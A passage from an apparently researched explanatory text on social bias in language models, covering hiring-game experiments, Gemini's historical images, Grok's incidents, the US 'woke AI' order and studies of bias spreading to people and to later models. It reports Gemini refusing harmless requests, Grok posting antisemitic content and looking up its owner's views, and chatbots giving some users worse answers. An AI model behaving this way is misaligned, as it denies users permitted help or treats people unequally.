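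Wu and colleagues measure the result with a stratification index. For each group, they take the share p of its jobs that falls in each of the four classes and calculate the entropy, a measure of how evenly the jobs are spread:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

The entropy is 2 if a group's jobs are spread equally over the four classes and 0 if they are all in one class. The index is 2 minus the average entropy of the groups, averaged again over repeated games:

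index = 2 − average H

The index runs from 0, for no segregation, to 2, for complete segregation. If every group had 70 percent of its jobs in one class, 20 percent in a second and 10 percent in a third, H would be 1.16 and the index 0.84. People who played the game also averaged 0.84. Random assignment scores 0.25 rather than 0 because a group that gets about ten jobs rarely gets an equal number in each class.

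The leading models of the time averaged 1.39, the score for a group with 85 percent of its jobs in one class and 15 percent in another. Their averages ranged from 0.89 for Qwen 2.5 72B, when it wrote out its reasoning, to 1.83 for OpenAI's o3. Within each family, newer and larger models segregated more, although they usually do better on standard bias benchmarks. One likely reason is that stronger models respond more to past results, which are mostly noise in this game.

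The invented names might already have carried associations. To check, the researchers gave the models single vacancies with no history, and the models' choices showed little segregation. In most models, the group that ended up as doctors also changed from game to game, about as much as with human players. Claude Sonnet 4 was an exception when it answered without reasoning. It had one of the highest indexes, 1.79, but its assignments were more alike across games. Some of its pattern may therefore come from the names or from the order of the groups, which was the same in every round.

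In another version, the groups did differ, each with a 90 percent success rate at its best class of job and 75 percent at its worst. After 40 rounds, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash named the best group for a job only 26 percent of the time, about as often as guessing would, and 80 rounds didn't help. The researchers attribute this to too little exploration, but even a model that explored perfectly would struggle. There are 16 combinations of group and job class, so 80 rounds allow five tries of each, and it takes hundreds of tries to reliably tell a 90 percent success rate from 85 percent. The result does show that the models were willing to name a best group on almost no evidence, though the question did ask them for one.

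### What reduced it

Asking models to reason step by step lowered the index in most cases, but often by too little to rule out chance. Raising the temperature to 1.5 made a significant difference in only one of four models. That makes sense if a model is confident in its choice, since a higher temperature mainly affects choices between options the model rates as similarly likely.

Making success rarer worked better. With a 10 percent success rate, the first choice usually fails and the model has to try someone else. Combining that rate with step-by-step reasoning lowered Llama 4 Maverick's index to 0.31. But employers can't choose how hard their jobs are. When the researchers set each job's success rate to GPT-4o's own estimate of what was realistic, that model's index was still 0.60 with reasoning and 0.82 without.

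The most effective remedy was a bonus for hiring people from different groups. On top of the point for a successful hire, the model earned 1/(1 + n) points, where n is the number of people from the same group it had already hired for that class of job. For example, it earned 1 extra point for the first Tufa hired for a class of job, 1/2 for the second and 1/3 for the third. With this bonus, almost every model segregated less than random assignment would, though Gemini 2.5 Flash remained biased. Telling models to be fair, or that the city valued diversity, helped less and was less reliable.

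The success of the bonus is not very surprising, because the bonus rewards the model for almost exactly what the index measures. The result shows that models can spread jobs evenly when the instructions give them a concrete reason to. But when some groups really were better at certain jobs, the bonus lowered the number of successful hires. An employer would have to decide whether to use it without knowing whether such differences existed. In the United States, rewarding a hiring tool for taking account of race would also raise legal questions.

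### From 40 rounds to a real employer

The effect also appears outside this game. Wu and colleagues got average indexes of 1.13 when models sent refugees to cities and 1.26 when the models assigned conscripts to military camps. The effect persisted when they ran two of the models as agents, which reason and then act through a software tool.

A bigger limitation is that the main game gives the model no information about applicants except their group. Adding each refugee's age and education lowered the average index by 0.70 and brought most models close to random assignment. Adding hair colour and the shape of a tattoo, which have little to do with settling in a city, lowered it by 0.42. Real applications contain much more than age and education, so the effect in hiring is probably smaller than 1.39 suggests. It may not disappear, though, because Claude and Gemini still scored around 0.7 with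 the extra information.

Models seem to rely on old stereotypes when the groups are real. The researchers replaced the invented groups with White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants, and used jobs that Americans associate with each. GPT-4o's index was 1.52 when it answered without reasoning, and this time its assignments were much the same in every game. This suggests that the assignments came from associations learned in training rather than from early luck. The result also fits the toy example of Julia and Ben, since a model can slightly favour Black applicants for one job and still sort groups into different jobs when it has several to fill.

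A screener that judges each application separately, as the models did in Gao and colleagues' test, keeps no record of earlier hires, so it can't form a bias this way. An agent could if it remembered whom it had hired and how they performed. Feedback in a real company would be slower and harder to interpret than in the game, and nobody has yet shown the effect there. But the employer, like the model, would see results only for the people it hired.

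## Grok, Gemini and the US order on "woke AI"

The models in the hiring game sorted the invented groups into different jobs without being told to. Google and Elon Musk's company xAI, by contrast, each deliberately steered a chatbot on matters of race or politics, and both later apologised for some of what it produced. In July 2025 the US government made intent a legal criterion for the models it buys, ruling out those whose developers intentionally encode ideological judgments.

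Much of this dispute is about political lean, a systematic preference for one side's positions. A model can have a political lean without a social bias. For example, it can favour lower taxes without treating anybody worse. The lean becomes a social bias when the model serves people differently because of their politics, or when political instructions lead it to insult a group, as happened with Grok.

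### Gemini's historical pictures

In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot began using an image model called Imagen 2 to make images of people. Google switched the feature off about three weeks later. Users had asked for historical figures such as Vikings and the American Founding Fathers and received pictures that showed them as the wrong race or sex.

Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's account in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google tuned the feature to show a range of people because someone who asks for football players, or a person walking a dog, may want to see that. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model also became more cautious than Google had intended and refused some harmless requests.

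Google was trying to fix the same problem that made every doctor "he" in the hospital letters. A rule to vary the people in a picture solves it when the request leaves open who they are, but makes the picture false when the historical record shows who they were.

Google therefore intended the variety but says it did not intend the errors. Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation* reports that some critics blamed a "pro-diversity bias" in Google's culture, while others saw a good-faith attempt that went wrong. The two readings are compatible, because a company can want diversity for political reasons and still not want a Black Viking. To tell them apart, we would need to know what Google's testers saw before the launch. If they saw such pictures and the company went ahead, it tolerated the errors, but if nobody asked for a historical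 figure, it skipped an obvious test.

### What xAI ordered from Grok

Grok is xAI's chatbot and also replies to posts on X, Musk's social network. In February 2025, users found that its instructions limited its use of sources that called Musk or Donald Trump leading spreaders of misinformation. According to VentureBeat, xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin blamed a new employee who had come from OpenAI and "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet".

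In May, Grok began posting about "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI blamed an unauthorised change on 14 May that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The instruction and the result match closely, so somebody intended the bias. Whether xAI intended it depends on whose intentions count as the company's. Even if one employee acted alone, the February incident had already given xAI a reason to require a second person's approval for such changes. xAI then promised to publish Grok's system prompts.

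The July case is harder to explain. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that early that month xAI updated its published instructions to tell Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The full line also required the claims to be well substantiated. Fortune (2025) reported that another new line told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made other antisemitic remarks.

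xAI blamed a code update, not the new "politically incorrect" line that the order of events would suggest. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI said the update, made at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, unexpectedly brought back a set of old instructions. The update was live for 16 hours.

The company then ran ablations, experiments that remove one part at a time to see which matters. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), it identified three lines as responsible. The first told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. A bot following these lines would tend to add more hate speech to a thread that already contained some.

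On this account, somebody wrote the three lines deliberately, the update accidentally restored them, and none of them was an instruction to praise Hitler. The antisemitism was therefore unintentional in the sense used here, but it was foreseeable, because the lines were instructions to match the tone of X users and not to worry about causing offence.

Outsiders can't fully check the account, because two sets of instructions changed within days of each other. The prompt history that xAI had published was also incomplete. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* (2025), Willison points out that it lacked the line about offending people.

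A few days later, users noticed that the newly released Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own. According to the company's explanation, also quoted by Willison, when somebody asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that xAI had made it, so it looked up what xAI or Musk had said. In a system prompt note reported by The Decoder (2025), xAI said this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and added an instruction to answer from independent analysis. If the explanation is right, Grok adopted its owner's views without anyone telling it to, so a match between a chatbot's answers and its owner's opinions doesn't prove that the owner ordered it.

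### Measuring Grok's lean

The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes a New York Times test of how Grok's answers had changed. Reporters used Grok's programming interface to ask it 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. They repeated the test with system prompts xAI had used over time, which roughly recreated earlier versions of Grok.

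By 11 July, the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mostly those about government or the economy. Its answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the Times' summary, quoted by FlowingData (2025).

If that means 21 questions against 14, a split at least that uneven would occur about three times in ten even if each shift were equally likely to go either way, so the count alone is weak evidence of a general move to the right. The division by topic suggests that the prompts had real but uneven effects, and individual answers changed a great deal. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to choose under the prompt of 16 May, but under the prompt of 6 July it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents.

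Most measurements of political lean can't reveal intent, because they measure only output. A common design uses prompt pairs with the politics reversed, such as requests for speeches supporting and opposing a tax cut. Suppose a model refuses or waters down 20 of 100 conservative requests and 5 of the matching liberal ones, a gap of 15 percentage points. A company could get that same gap by telling its raters to mark down conservative arguments, by happening to hire raters who disliked those arguments, or by failing to correct a lean that the model learned from the web.

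The Times' design is more informative because it varies the instructions. If the underlying model stayed the same, any consistent difference in answers between two prompts must come from the prompts, which people write. The Times also tested a business version without xAI's editorial instructions, and its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The slant in the public version therefore came largely from the instructions, though the test can't show whether the people who wrote them wanted each answer.

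Musk's public statements help show whether changes to Grok's answers were intentional. When Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, he promised to "fix that by morning". The answer then became low fertility rates, one of his own concerns, as Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) recounts. He had also promised to fix Grok's answer about political violence after a user complained that it was too progressive. A promise to change an answer is good evidence of intent when new instructions and the promised kind of answer follow.

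Musk would presumably say that he was removing a bias, and Google could say the same about varying the football players in Gemini's images. Evidence that someone meant to change a model's answers doesn't show whether the old or the new answers were biased.

### Built in or picked up

The best argument that developers build a political slant into their models starts from post-training, which needs a standard for good answers. According to an explanation published by CBS News, developers write detailed manuals setting out their preferred ethical stances, and human reviewers or other AI systems use these manuals to grade answers. Whoever writes such a manual is deliberately putting values into the model, whether or not they think of those values as political.

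Documents from xAI show how specific the guidance can be. Business Insider reported in February 2025 that the company told its "tutors", who label and rate text, to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". One practice question asked whether it is acceptable to misgender Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender former athlete, to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The documents also said that Grok shouldn't impose opinions on users, so they did not simply order a right-wing slant. But managers still decided which political errors raters should look for, and a company with different politics could write the opposite list.

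People who see the slant as a by-product can point to Grok as well. Musk wanted an alternative to "woke" chatbots and controlled the company that trained it, yet users complained that Grok was woke too. When the psychologist Jordan Peterson complained, Musk replied that Grok had learned from an internet "overrun with woke nonsense" (TechCentral). In July 2025 Musk said he had spent hours trying to fix Grok with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (Maginative). The leftward shifts in the Times' test also fit this view. If the lean came only from guidelines written by left-leaning companies, a company with the opposite aims should have been able to avoid it.

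The argument is good but not conclusive. Musk has an interest in blaming the data, and his tutors may have preferred answers they agreed with despite the guidance. Grok could also have picked up habits from other chatbots' answers posted online, in which case xAI didn't intend the lean but another company may have. Shared web text and shared post-training methods would explain equally well why Grok without its instructions resembles ChatGPT and Gemini.

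An experiment could separate these explanations. A developer would measure a pretrained model's lean, then post-train copies of it with different rater manuals and different groups of raters, and measure each copy again. Wang and colleagues did something similar for the reversed hiring gaps when they compared models before and after post-training.

The two sides are partly describing different stages of a model's development. Pretraining gives the model a starting lean that probably nobody chose. The developer then has several chances to change that lean, and a developer that measures it and leaves it alone is tolerating it.

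### Executive Order 14319 and memorandum M-26-04

President Trump took the first view. His *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, Executive Order 14319 of 23 July 2025, warns of ideological biases "built into AI models" and gives three examples without naming the models. The first is the historical pictures, which it attributes to training that put diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) ahead of accuracy. In the second, a model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. In the third, a model asserted that a user should not misgender anyone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse, a scenario close to the question xAI gave its tutors.

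The order's examples are not equally strong. The second is in effect a paired test, and it shows unequal treatment by race if the refusal was consistent. None of the examples proves that a developer wanted the result, and Google's account of the first contradicts the order on this point.

The order doesn't regulate private use. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles:

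- **Truth-seeking.** Models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must be nonpartisan and must not slant their answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in the output, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

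The ban's exception lets a model write a conservative speech for a user who requests one. A developer can also meet the requirement to be open about its ideological judgments by disclosing the system prompt. On that reading, a slanted instruction that xAI had published would be less of a problem under the ban than an unpublished one, though the model would still have to be neutral.

The order describes DEI broadly, including discrimination by race or sex, "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" and the incorporation of concepts such as unconscious bias. A developer that trained its model to write about more female engineers might therefore be at risk of violating the order, while one that left the model's stereotype in place would not have intentionally encoded anything. A rule against intentional bias can thus discourage developers from correcting stereotypes that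 their models learned unintentionally.

The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, turned the order into working rules in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The memo, by the office's director, Russell Vought, restates the order's principles but leaves out the phrase "such as DEI". Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* notes that the word "woke" appears only in the order's title, although David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had said the order was mainly aimed at DEI.

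Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model, system or data, guidance for users, and a way to report outputs that break the principles. For riskier uses they can also ask for:

- the system prompts, and the kinds of output that safety filters block
- steps in training that affect accuracy, and any training done abroad
- changes made to comply with foreign regulations
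- the methods and results of bias tests, such as prompt pairs on political topics
- changes that a reseller or other intermediary made to the developer's model

The memorandum advises agencies not to demand a model's internal numbers where possible. It doesn't ban any particular model, as Mondaq points out, and it exempts national security systems. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the memorandum expires after two years unless the office extends it. Under the order, a vendor that loses a contract for failing to correct a violation must pay for its model's removal.

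### From intent to output and back

The order proved difficult to put into contracts. The clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) goes well beyond intentional encoding by making vendors responsible for how the model behaves by default, whatever the cause. It also requires tests for ideological and demographic bias. If a vendor doesn't fix a violation in time, the department can withhold payment, suspend functions or end the contract.

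The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, changed its AI contract clause twice. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the two drafts, and *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the final clause.

| 2026 | Document | What the vendor must do |
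|---|---|---|
| March | First GSA draft | Make "commercial efforts" to ensure the system follows the two principles |
| May | Energy Department clause | Ensure default answers don't promote or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint |
| June | Second GSA draft | Ensure the system follows the principles, with no allowance for effort |
| October | Final GSA clause | Use "reasonable efforts" to make the model answer factually and prioritise accuracy and objectivity |

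The June draft listed ways a slant could enter, including training data selection, fine-tuning and system prompts. Many vendors resell or adapt models that other companies trained, and they objected. An industry coalition wrote that such contractors "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final clause dropped most of the language on "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding partisan judgments.

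The shorter clause still lets the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend them at any time. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she didn't know exactly what that phrase meant and feared officials could use it to reject vendors whose content they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the clause left some room for political misuse, but less than the drafts had.

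The Pentagon went back to the original principles. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that a memo of 20 October gives purchasing staff template questions and contract language for enforcing those principles. Compliance is mandatory, but each part of the department can adapt the wording.

The Energy Department's wording also brings the two principles into conflict. A truthful answer to the question about political violence may well disadvantage one side, and the clause doesn't specify which principle takes priority. The clause also judges a vendor on its model's output regardless of the vendor's intent, which resembles the disparate-impact rules that the same administration has been moving away from elsewhere.

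### Documents that would show intent

System instructions are the most direct evidence because they show what someone told the model to do, and a tester can remove a line and see what changes. But they don't show what the writer hoped the model would do as a result, as the July instructions illustrate, and a company may publish only some of them. A dated history of every prompt in use, naming who approved each change, would be much better evidence than the current text alone.

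Training guidelines and rater manuals cover decisions that system prompts don't. Instructions in a manual to mark down one side's arguments would be strong evidence of an intended slant. A neutral manual would be weaker evidence that no slant was intended, since managers can also choose which raters to hire and whose ratings to keep. The Decoder noted in July 2025 that xAI had published its prompts but very little about its training data or alignment methods.

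Internal messages can show what people knew and wanted, but their date matters. After the Gemini pictures had become a public embarrassment, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in a note reviewed by NPR (2024) that the results were "completely unacceptable and we got it wrong". The note is evidence of how Google reacted, but it reveals little about what the team expected when it tuned the model. Messages about test results from the weeks before the launch would be far more useful.

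Memorandum M-26-04 lists system prompts and bias tests among the things agencies may request, but not rater manuals or internal messages. An agency that received everything on the list might still be unable to tell whether a developer had intended a slant or overlooked it. The agency could enforce neutral output, within the limits of its tests, but it would have trouble enforcing the ban on intentionally encoding a slant unless the developer had written its intentions into the system prompt.

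## How biased output shapes people and later models

A biased model can spread its bias to the people who use it, who may make more biased decisions or adopt more biased views, and to later models trained on text it has written. Short experiments show clearly that people follow biased advice. There is much less evidence that such advice changes what people think of a social group, or that any change lasts.

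### Choosing candidates with a biased assistant

Most employers that use AI in hiring have a person check its work. In a 2024 survey, only 21 percent of companies rejected applicants without human review. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reviewers correct a biased system.

They recruited 528 people in the United States to screen applicants for 16 jobs. Half the jobs, such as nurse practitioner, paid at least $110,000 a year, and half, such as housekeeper, paid about $30,000 to $35,000. For each vacancy, participants had four minutes to read five men's résumés and choose three to interview. Two candidates were white and two belonged to one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and these four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified, which helped hide the purpose of the study and catch participants who weren't paying attention.

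Participants screened the first set of candidates without recommendations. They then screened three more sets with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations, in random order. The researchers scripted the recommendations instead of using a live model. They based the moderate bias on tests of three real models that rank résumés by how closely they match a job description, and also tested the reverse bias. The severely biased recommendations included only white candidates or only non-white ones.

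Anyone who picks three of the four qualified candidates must take two from one group and one from the other. The table shows the percentage of cases in which white candidates were the majority, in the system's advice and in people's choices.

| Advice | System, high-paid jobs | People, high-paid jobs | System, low-paid jobs | People, low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49 | – | 41 |
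| Neutral | 50 | 49 | 50 | 54 |
| Moderate, as in real models | 74 | 75 | 77 | 70 |
| Moderate, reversed | 26 | 25 | 24 | 23 |
| Severe, matching stereotypes | 100 | 90 | 0 | 14 |
| Severe, reversed | 0 | 9 | 100 | 85 |

When the advice was moderately biased, which is the realistic case, people's choices did not differ significantly from it. People given severely biased advice reduced the bias slightly, but still favoured the recommended group 85 to 91 percent of the time.

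Even when most of the interviews went to white candidates, one in three went to a non-white candidate, so the 90 percent figure is not white candidates' share of interviews. In the condition that produced that figure, each white candidate had about a 95 percent chance of an interview and each non-white candidate about 55 percent. Without advice, candidates in both groups had about a 75 percent chance.

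The four candidates were about equally good, so someone with no racial preference who used the recommendation as a tie-breaker would have made the same choices. The experiment shows how a biased tool could cause allocative harm despite human review, but it is not evidence that anyone's opinion of a race changed.

People followed the advice whichever group it favoured, so the effect on real hiring depends on the particular tool's bias. An employer using one of the newer chat models that preferred Black-sounding names in the tests described earlier might favour Black candidates as a result.

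### Who resisted the advice

According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), bias dropped 13 percent when participants took an implicit association test before screening candidates. The study's analysis supports a weaker claim, because although people who took the test first made less stereotyped choices, none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant. The overall effect was also on which race people preferred for each type of job, not on how closely they followed the AI's advice.

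Some participants resisted advice that matched stereotypes. Among those who said the recommendations were not important to them, severely biased advice of this kind changed choices by only 4 percent on average, while severely biased advice in the opposite direction changed them by 49 percent. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people recognise a familiar bias more easily than an unfamiliar one. Participants rated the advice after making their choices, so those who had ignored it may have been describing what they did, but that wouldn't explain why advice against stereotypes changed this group's choices so much more.

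Earlier experiments had mixed results on whether people amplify or correct a system's bias. Wilson and colleagues cite one by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), with German and Turkish job candidates, in which people relied less on the system's advice when they noticed it was biased.

### After the system is switched off

Noticing an AI's mistakes does not always stop people from adopting its bias. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, had people diagnose an invented disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in an image. A simulated AI gave good advice on most images but was always wrong about those with 40 percent dark cells and 60 percent light cells.

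In one experiment, people using the AI misclassified 35 percent of these images, compared with 6 percent for people working alone. After the researchers switched the AI off, the first group still misclassified 18 percent, compared with 5 percent for the second. The first group also tended to repeat the AI's error on new images that were exactly half dark and half light.

In another experiment, the error rate fell only from 37 to 33 percent when the AI was turned off. Practising alone first did not protect people, whose error rate rose from 7 to 37 percent once the AI was turned on. About four in five participants said they had noticed the AI making mistakes.

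Vicente and Matute write that biased advice can influence behaviour in the long term, but they tested people without the AI immediately after the assisted phase. The task was also about an invented disease, not social groups. People have no earlier opinions about such a disease, but they have a lifetime of experience with men and women.

Warnings help to some extent. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), a general notice that AI systems can be biased and wrong lowered errors on the affected images from about 30 to 17 percent while the AI was on, and from about 28 to 14 percent after it was turned off. In a further experiment, people who had read the warning and used the AI still made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

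*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) traces a bias from people to a model and back to other people. Fifty participants briefly saw groups of 12 faces and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Half the groups were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time. An image-recognition network trained on their answers did so 65 percent of the time.

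New participants then judged more groups of faces. They gave their own answer first, then saw the network's answer and could change theirs. Over six blocks of trials, the share of "more sad" among their first answers rose from 51 to 61 percent. They gave these first answers before seeing the network's answer for each group, so they must have learned the bias from earlier trials, not just copied it.

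People who saw other people's answers showed no such drift, partly because those answers were less biased than the network's. Beliefs about the source also mattered. When participants thought the network's answers came from a person, their share of "more sad" answers reached only 55 percent.

*Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that knowing text came from AI had no overall effect on how much people agreed with statements about gender.

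Working with a system can also improve people's judgment. In another of Glickman and Sharot's tasks, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots went to the right. Their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points after they worked with an accurate algorithm.

### From choices to attitudes

One of Glickman and Sharot's experiments involved a social stereotype. They asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for photos of financial managers, and 85 percent of the results showed white men. Participants looked at six faces at a time, one man and one woman from each of three racial groups, and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32 percent of the time before seeing the generated photos and 38 percent afterwards. In a comparison group that saw abstract patterns instead, the figure went from 28 to 27 percent.

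Participants' beliefs about who holds a job probably did change, but that is different from a change in their views about who would be good at it. They may also have treated the photos as information or guessed what the researchers were looking for.

Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025), in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, came closer to measuring attitudes. Their 782 participants chose character traits to match their first impressions of strangers' faces, alone and then with AI advice about new faces. In two of the four experiments, GPT-3.5 wrote the advice as short character descriptions. Stereotyped advice made people's impressions of men and women more stereotyped. Advice that contradicted the stereotypes removed and even reversed the original bias, though it influenced people less than stereotyped advice did.

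The researchers chose the traits GPT-3.5 wrote about, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of the model's own bias. It also recorded people's impressions while the advice was on screen, so it doesn't show what they would think of the next stranger they met without it.

Studies published in 2026 measure attitudes more directly, though only political ones. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about public questions while an assistant suggested how to continue their sentences. Their views moved towards the assistant's, while a control group's views didn't shift. The researchers had recorded participants' opinions weeks earlier, which makes it easier to tell a change of mind from a difference that already existed. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important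 topics* adds that the second experiment used GPT-4 and topics such as the death penalty and votes for people with felony convictions.

The researchers in that study set the assistant's slant, but a model can also influence opinions without being told to. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which accurate chatbot summaries of history, written in reply to neutral questions, shifted readers' social and political opinions.

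People can become harder to persuade when they suspect a model is biased. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions over three rounds of conversation. A short warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party made it 28 percent less persuasive. But ChatGPT was arguing for the view most economists hold, so the warning made people less receptive to information that was probably correct. A good warning would help people reject biased advice without rejecting accurate advice.

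The claim that biased models make a society more prejudiced is an extrapolation from short-term changes in choices, impressions and political views. None of these experiments measured prejudice weeks after people had used a model. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI*, which covers another study of political opinions, notes that the researchers recorded only immediate effects. Political views, such as those on the death penalty, may also be related to prejudice against a group but are distinct from it.

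Glickman and Sharot point out that even temporary effects of biased output could matter because so many people use AI. An employer who rejects a candidate because of biased advice has harmed that candidate, even if the advice no longer influences the employer a month later. For the prejudice to last, it would have to survive everything else people read and hear, including advice from models with other biases.

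### When models learn from other models

People post model-written text online, and developers collect web pages to train new models. A bias could therefore pass from one model to the next, and it would grow if each model exaggerated the bias it had learned.

Take the earlier example of a corpus in which 80 percent of the pronouns for nurses are "she". Suppose each model learns its corpus's proportions exactly and then writes at a temperature of 0.7, which favours likely words. Suppose also that a fixed share, m, of the sentences about nurses in the next corpus comes from that model, that the rest is human text in which "she" stays at 80 percent, and that nobody filters or corrects anything. If s is the share of "she" in one corpus, then:

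share in the model's writing = s^(1/0.7) / [s^(1/0.7) + (1 − s)^(1/0.7)]

share in the next corpus = (1 − m) × 0.80 + m × share in the model's writing

The first model writes "she" for nurses 87.9 percent of the time. If it wrote 30 percent of the next corpus's sentences about nurses, and 80 percent of the rest use "she", the overall share using "she" is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 87.9 = 82.4 percent. The table extends this calculation over three generations of models.

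| Model-written share | Original corpus | After 1 model | After 2 models | After 3 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 83.0% | 83.2% |
| 50% | 80.0% | 83.9% | 85.7% | 86.4% |
| 100% | 80.0% | 87.9% | 94.4% | 98.3% |

When 30 percent of the training text is model-written, the human text limits the bias, and the more common pronoun's share levels off at about 83 percent. Without any human text, "he" almost disappears within three generations. At a temperature of 1, the models would reproduce the proportions in their training text, and the more common pronoun's share would stay at 80 percent on average.

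The loop can also weaken a stereotype. In Gadhia and colleagues' test, post-training roughly tripled the odds that a character in a story was a woman. If 20 percent of the engineers in a corpus were women, a model with that shift would make about 44 percent of its engineers women. If model-written text made up 30 percent of the next corpus, the share of women among its engineers would rise to 27 percent. The same shift would also raise the share of women among nurses, which would strengthen the stereotype that nurses are women.

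Glickman and Sharot found some evidence about when a model exaggerates a bias in its training data by retraining their network on two artificial sets of answers, each with "more sad" in 53 percent of cases. When the answers were otherwise accurate, the network also answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time. When the answers were random, it answered "more sad" every time. Random answers have no connection to the faces, so the best guess is always the more common answer.

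This suggests that exaggeration is worst when the input gives a model little information, such as a request for a story about a nurse with no other details. But the network classified images and went through only one round of training on human answers, so the result is weak evidence about how quickly a bias would grow across generations of language models.

The assumption that human text stays the same is also doubtful. If people write with assistants that change their sentences and opinions, some of the bias will enter the training data in text attributed to humans. A quality filter that favours pages resembling chatbot conversations, as Olmo 3's did, could also make model-written pages a much larger share of the training data than of the web.

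## Chatbots that give some users worse answers

Most of the biases described so far affect people a model writes about or judges. A chatbot can also cause allocative harm to some of its users by giving them less accurate answers than it gives others, refusing them more often, or costing them more for the same text.

### The same question with a biography attached

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on 1,817 multiple-choice questions, 1,000 from the science exam set SciQ and 817 from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. The models answered each question by itself and then with a short first-person biography before it. The biography did not change which answer was correct, so accuracy should have stayed the same.

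The biographies varied the user's education, English and country. One user, Dr. Sharon Williams, was a neuroscientist from Boston. Another, Alexei, came from a small Russian village, wrote broken English and liked fishing and old cars. Because such users differ in many ways, the researchers also wrote pairs of biographies for users from the United States and Iran that differed in education but had the same hobbies and very similar language. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for these pairs.

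| Model and test | No biography | US, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, more educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |
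| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |

On the science questions, Claude scored 2.4 points lower for the less educated American user than for the educated one. For the Iranian users, the gap was 25.5 points. GPT-4's scores hardly changed. Llama 3 scored lower on science with every biography than without one, but its score was lower for the educated American than for the less educated one. On TruthfulQA, every biography raised its score. The biographies clearly affected Llama 3's scores, but these comparisons don't show that it gave educated users better answers.

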